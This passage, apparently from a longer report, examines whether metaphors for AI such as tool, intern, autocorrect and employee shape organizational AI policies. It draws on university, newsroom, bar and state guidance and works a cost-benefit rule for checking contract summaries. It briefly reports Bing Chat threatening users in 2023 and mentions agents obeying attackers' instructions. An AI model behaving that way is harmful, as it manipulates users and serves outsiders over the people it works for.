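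A small effect on individuals can matter more when a committee votes. Suppose nine members decide by majority vote whether to ban entering client data into chatbots, and each decides independently. If each has a 53.4% chance of supporting the ban, it passes about 58% of the time. If another metaphor raises that chance to 61.0%, as in the crime experiment, the ban passes about 75% of the time. The metaphor matters much less when nearly everyone already agrees. If each member has an 85% chance of supporting the ban, it passes more than 99% of the time, and it still passes about 97% of the time if a metaphor lowers that chance by 7.6 points. The duty to check citations probably also had enough support that a different metaphor would not have changed the result.

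Members of real committees influence each other's decisions. One member can persuade the others that a comparison is misleading, or a respected chair can get everyone to adopt it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review of research on framing that its effects are powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always describe an issue differently to themselves or to others. Drafters, who may spend months on a document, have many chances to do so. FrameWorks watched people discuss AI in six groups of six, which is closer to how a committee works. But it used those sessions to test definitions, values and explanations, and published no figures for how much the groups' views changed.

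Drafters also start from older rules, and people with settled views may be harder to move. In two of the 2011 experiments, 63% of Democrats' and independents' answers matched the metaphor, compared with 49% of Republicans', which is no better than chance. In the Schiffs' experiment, legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond to the e-mails. Neither result is about committees, but both suggest that a description has more influence where people have not yet made up their minds. In 2023 Boston had to decide whether employees should disclose that a chatbot had helped with a memo, and a city's older rules offered little guidance on that question. A metaphor would have been more likely to change that decision than to change who was responsible for the memo.

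## Does the metaphor choose the control, or does the rule choose the metaphor?

The table below lists the main comparisons, with a grade from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest) for the evidence that each one shaped the control beside it. "Against" marks evidence that the control did not depend on the comparison.

| Comparison | Fault it leads people to expect | Who answers for errors | Control beside it | What it hides | Grade |
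|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | An old or unreliable source | The person who relies on the result | Look up each case in a legal database | The model can invent the source | 2 |
| Autocorrect | A wrong word | The sender | Review the text and answer for it | False facts that rereading won't reveal | 2, then 3 against |
| Stochastic parrot | Fluent text without meaning | Nobody, which is the objection | Don't ask it questions | Models can solve new problems | 2 |
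| Junior assistant | Overconfidence and poor judgment | The supervising lawyer | Review the work, and don't delegate legal judgment | The supplier can replace the model | 2 |
| Outside contractor | Work the client didn't expect a stranger to do | The lawyer | Get the client's consent | The same product also does routine research | 2 |
| Employee | Poor work, or work outside the job | The manager, in theory | Separate login, narrow access, a named manager | Outsiders can give it instructions | 1; at grade 4, almost no average effect on review |
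| Listener that remembers | Repeating a secret | The person who typed it | Keep confidential information out | Storage, training and memory are different risks | 2 |
| Cloud storage | A break-in or lost files | The lawyer who chose the supplier | Vet the supplier and its contract | The supplier may train on the files | 2 |
| Confusable deputy | Obeying an attacker | The organization that gave it powers | Limit what it can do | Errors that no attacker causes | 2 |
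| Laboratory equipment | None in particular | The inventor | Ask whether a human conceived the invention | The model may have proposed it | Weak 3 |
| Expert witness | Unreliable methods | The side that offers the evidence | Test reliability before trial | Nobody can cross-examine a program | 2, then 3 against |

Most of the links are grade 2, so the evidence that metaphors influence controls consists largely of drafters' stated reasons, which may not be why they adopted the rules.

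### Where the comparison makes a difference

A comparison matters most when drafters already have several rules and must decide which one applies. In North Carolina, a lawyer generally needs no permission to use AI as a research tool, but needs the client's informed consent to use it like an outside contractor. The comparison therefore determines whether the client hears about the use and can refuse it. How a lawyer thinks of the product, as cloud storage or as a listener, can also affect whether she uploads the client's files.

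In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) found that some British universities list AI in their penalty tables next to ghost-writers and essay mills, which sell finished essays to students. At some universities the penalties include revoking a degree after graduation. A university that compared AI to a tutor would have little reason to put it in that table.

Metaphors may also affect who gets blamed, but writers disagree about how. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that presenting an output as the system's "judgement" can dilute accountability, and that such language can eventually shape legal duties. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a radiology paper arguing that calling software an "assistant" lets responsibility shift away from the radiologist, while "tool" keeps it there.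 But according to *Imposing AI* (2025), which examines how companies present generative AI in their products, "assistant" puts responsibility on the user, because an assistant needs correct instructions.

Both effects are plausible. If a hospital calls its program an "assistant", then after a missed tumor the radiologist could blame the assistant, and the software company could blame the radiologist's instructions. Calling it a "tool" doesn't settle who is responsible either, since *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) points out that people can use the word while handing their judgment to the program. The hospital would do better to name the person responsible for the diagnosis.

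### Why almost everyone requires a human check

The duty to check a model's output is harder to attribute to a metaphor. Drafters who compared a model to a search engine, autocorrect or a paralegal all told a person to review its output. If every comparison leads to the same control, none of them explains it. Existing duties explain it better. US ethics committees had a rule on supervising nonlawyers long before ChatGPT, and courts already held lawyers responsible for what they signed.

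Newsrooms adopted the same control, human supervision, from a different tradition. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) collected 52 AI guidelines from news organizations and professional bodies in 12 countries, the latest from July 2023. About 85% required human supervision and 90% required disclosure. Editors answer for what they publish whether a reporter, a freelancer or a program wrote it, so they already had a reason to require supervision before they encountered any metaphor for language models.

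Liability can lead a firm to both the control and the metaphor. A firm that will have to pay if an AI summary misses a clause has a reason to review every summary, and "treat it like an intern" is then a convenient way to explain the review to staff. An insurer could have the same effect by asking on a renewal form whether the firm checks AI output. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a firm's published policy is unlikely to mention its insurance form.

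Suppliers' terms have a more visible effect. Boston relaxed its rule on private data once it had its own tools and supplier contracts. Published policies often omit this influence too. Only about 10% of the newsroom guidelines mentioned any dependence on technology companies.

### The word "tool" fits strict and lenient policies

Miller, Sachdeva and Walker (2025), in *AI Conceptualization and Policy Permissibility*, tested whether the word a university uses for AI is correlated with how strict its AI policy is. Three raters scored policies at 146 leading US research universities from 1 (radically restrictive) to 10 (radically permissive). They also recorded whether each university described AI as a tool, a resource or a combination.

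By their ratings, 128 universities described AI as a tool. Of these, 24 had restrictive policies, 78 had balanced ones and 26 had permissive ones. The most common metaphor in university policies is therefore a weak indicator of how strict a policy is.

Miller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about "resource", which they never found with a restrictive policy. In their statistical model, describing AI as a resource multiplied the odds of a more permissive policy by about 116. But the category came up only three times, and the standard error implies a range from about 8 to about 1,700. The raters also put a policy in this category if it used a plain name such as "LLMs", which isn't a metaphor. And because each rater scored both the wording and the strictness, seeing that a policy was permissive may have made a rater more likely to classify its wording as "resource".

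The raters' agreement on wording was low by one standard measure, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.28, below the 0.667 that Becker and colleagues give as the lowest conceivable limit. Miller and colleagues reply that alpha falls when one category is rare, and report 0.82 on a different measure. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the metaphor came before the rule. A university that already wants students to use AI has a good reason to list it among its resources, next to the library.

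The university's policy may not contain the rule that a student has to follow. LaFrance (2026) found in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* that flagship public universities in the United States typically leave decisions about teaching to individual courses. A student at a university that consistently calls AI a tool could find it banned in one class and encouraged in the next.

### Misconduct rules that came before the AI policy

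The best evidence that rules come first is from Britain. Illingworth looked for AI policies at 163 degree-awarding institutions and found 96 that were publicly available. He compared how often the policies used words associated with education, such as "literacy", and words associated with detecting cheating, such as "penalty". By this measure, 86% were mainly educational.

He then read 19 of them closely and judged only five to be genuinely educational. In 12 cases the word count had been misleading. Loughborough University, for example, refers to honesty and good scholarship in its policy, but it tells students to save the AI's outputs, write an acknowledgment, describe how they used the AI and reference it. Illingworth regards this as a way to preserve evidence for misconduct investigations.

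A policy's place on the university's website was a better guide to its character than its vocabulary was. Seven of the 19 policies were mainly within rules on academic misconduct, and six of those seven concentrated on detection. In every case Illingworth examined, the misconduct rules were older than the AI guidance, so descriptions of AI cannot have produced those rules.

The dates don't show why a university put AI under misconduct. Officials may have thought of ChatGPT as an essay mill and so sent the question to the people who handle cheating, in which case the metaphor led to the rule. Or those people may simply have acted first. Minutes of the early meetings might show which happened. The study is also limited because Illingworth did the close reading alone, guided by principles from a book he co-wrote, and chose the 19 policies for variety.

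Drafters who inherit a rule still have a choice. Durham University's policy is part of its misconduct rules, yet it distinguishes misconduct from behavior that is merely "unwise or unethical," which it does not punish as misconduct.

### Copied guidance

Copying can spread a comparison and a control together even if neither led to the other, as when the National League of Cities reprinted Boston's autocorrect passage. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,539 pages of school guidance from 35 US states and Puerto Rico for copying. Wyoming reproduced a template from the nonprofit TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. States that share a template shouldn't be counted as independent cases of drafters reaching the same rule.

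The states took less from each other. They cited other states' work 61 times but adopted something specific in only eight of those cases. North Carolina and Ohio, for example, built on Washington's model for how students should use AI.

Existing law probably explains some of the agreement too. Data privacy appears in 35 of the 36 documents, and 29 cite FERPA, the federal law on student records. Deepfakes appear in only half of the documents and AI companion apps in 22%. This pattern is consistent with drafters starting from topics on which they had a law to cite, though deepfakes and companion apps are also newer concerns. Algorithmic bias fits this explanation less well. It appears in 35 documents, but schools have no law on it as familiar as FERPA. Memon and colleagues did not classify the documents by metaphor, so their study can't rule out that metaphors also had some influence.

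Newsrooms seem to have copied less. Becker and colleagues compared guidelines by the five-word sequences they shared and found some borrowed wording, but on average the AI guidelines were less similar to one another than a sample of ten general editorial guidelines were. Many newsrooms apparently wrote the same supervision rule in their own words, which suggests that the rule comes more from a shared professional duty than from a shared template. However, the researchers machine-translated 31 of the 52 documents, so they may have missed some borrowed phrases.

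Organizations with similar policies can also have different habits. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that organizations' approval steps and audit procedures will become more alike than their daily practices. Only 8% of the newsroom guidelines mentioned any way of enforcing the rules. A metaphor may therefore affect how carefully an editor reads a draft more than it affects whether the policy requires her to read it.

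### Replacing the vocabulary

If comparisons mislead people, organizations could try to do without them. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that words such as "memory", "trust" and "judgment" lead organizations to govern AI agents as if they were people. The paper offers six questions for reviewing a policy, such as whether the policy gives an agent more freedom because of its track record, and whether it fails to name a human who answers for each output. It also proposes replacement terms, including "retrieved context" for "memory", "output selection" for "decision" and "performance-based reliability" for "trust".

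"Performance-based reliability" is a useful idea. If a clerk has processed 10,000 invoices correctly, her manager has learned something about her character and might trust her with an unusual payment. If an agent has the same record, the bank can expect it to handle similar invoices, but Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that the record is little evidence of how it would handle an unusual one. They would limit an agent's authority to the conditions in which it has already performed well.

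Lasser-Chere and colleagues make a conceptual argument and present no data on whether new vocabulary changes anyone's rules. They open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft described the model as becoming "confused" in long conversations and limited their length. The three authors think a statistical description would have made other remedies easier to see, such as a separate filter on the output. But they accept that limiting the length makes sense under either description, so the example doesn't show that the word "confused" determined the control. Two of them work at Redpanda, a software company, and the paper refers readers to the company's system for controlling agents.

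Some of the new terms are also no clearer than the old ones. In the English judges' warning that chatbots remember every question, replacing "remember" with "retrieved context" would describe a memory feature but not storage or training. "The company may keep what you type and train on it" covers both, and any judge would understand it. "Post-hoc mirage," the proposed term for a model's explanation of its own behavior, is itself a metaphor.

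Nanna Inie, Zukerman and Emily Bender suggest simpler changes in a 2026 paper on human-like descriptions of AI. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* that they sort such descriptions into eight categories, including emotions, human roles and names. They would replace "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", which makes clear who acted. At the company where people ask why an agent called Kevin made a mistake, a manager who followed this advice would instead ask why the finance team approved Kevin's figures, which is more likely to lead to a better check.

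Other parts of the advice would remove useful warnings. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to saying that AI can "make up" facts. But Schwartz needed to hear that "ChatGPT makes up cases" before he relied on *Varghese*, and he would not have learned that from "probabilistic automation", the proposed substitute for "artificial intelligence".

New wording may not change behavior much. In the ALEX-3 experiment, calling an AI tool an employee barely changed the average manager's review, so calling it a tool again would probably not make most reviewers more careful.

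### "Tool" is a comparison too

Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions mean little to the average user, and they too describe a model as a tool that a person uses. "Tool" is one of the public's 20 metaphors in *From tools to thieves*, where it covers things as different as a hammer and a calculator. Someone who pictures a calculator may see no need to check the model's answers.

The word "tool" also has critics. Glessmer plans to say "AI products" instead, as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, argues that calling AI a helpful tool hides how much AI guides students' thinking. Even *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, which recommends descriptions based on proven capabilities, uses the term "agentic tool" for systems that pursue goals with some autonomy.

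A comparison gives people who are new to language models a quick place to start. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) call metaphors "inherently partial" and propose a spectrum of them for chatbot design. An organization could similarly use a different comparison for each decision, such as cloud storage for deciding what to upload and a junior colleague's draft for deciding how to review output. It should still state each rule in plain words, so that an employee who takes the comparison too literally knows what to do.

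### A rule for contract summaries, written two ways

Suppose a law firm has a model summarize 600 supply contracts for a client, and a lawyer whose time costs $200 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each summary against its contract.

A partner who thinks of the model as an intern might tell staff to check every summary at first, then one in ten once the work is good. Staff would understand this at once. Checking all 600 summaries would take 150 hours, and checking one in ten would take 15. But the rule doesn't define good work or distinguish a wrong address from a missed renewal clause.

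To base the rule on measured error rates, the partner first runs the model on 300 similar contracts that lawyers have already summarized, and counts the errors in each item. Checking an item is worthwhile if

p × c × L > k

where p is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L is the average loss from an uncaught error, and k is the cost of the check. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the results might look like this:

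| Item | Errors in 300 | Loss per uncaught error | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's address | 1 | $50 | $0.13 | $5 | Don't check |
| End date | 3 | $1,000 | $8 | $5 | Check |
| Automatic renewal | 18 | $5,000 | $240 | $10 | Check |

The two checks take four and a half minutes per contract, or 45 hours in total. At a 6% error rate, about 36 of the 600 summaries get the renewal terms wrong, and reviewers would catch about 29 of these. A lawyer who checked one summary in ten would catch about three. The intern rule doesn't require a supervisor who finds three such errors to check the rest, though a sensible one would.

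The partner has to guess the losses, but some decisions stay the same even if the guesses are poor. Checking the renewal terms would be worthwhile even if an uncaught error cost only $250. The case for checking the end date is less clear, because three errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.9%, and at the low end the check costs more than it saves.

Testing also takes time. If lawyers had to read the 300 test contracts from scratch, that would add at least 75 hours, and the total of 120 hours would be only a little less than checking everything would take. The test makes sense for a firm that gets such jobs every month and repeats the test when the supplier changes the model. A firm with 40 contracts should read them all, and for that firm the intern comparison is good enough.

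The firm also can't learn from error rates whether it may upload the contracts or must ask the client first. For that, the partner has to check the contracts' confidentiality terms and the state bar's rules, where it may still matter whether the bar compares the model to a tool or to outside help.
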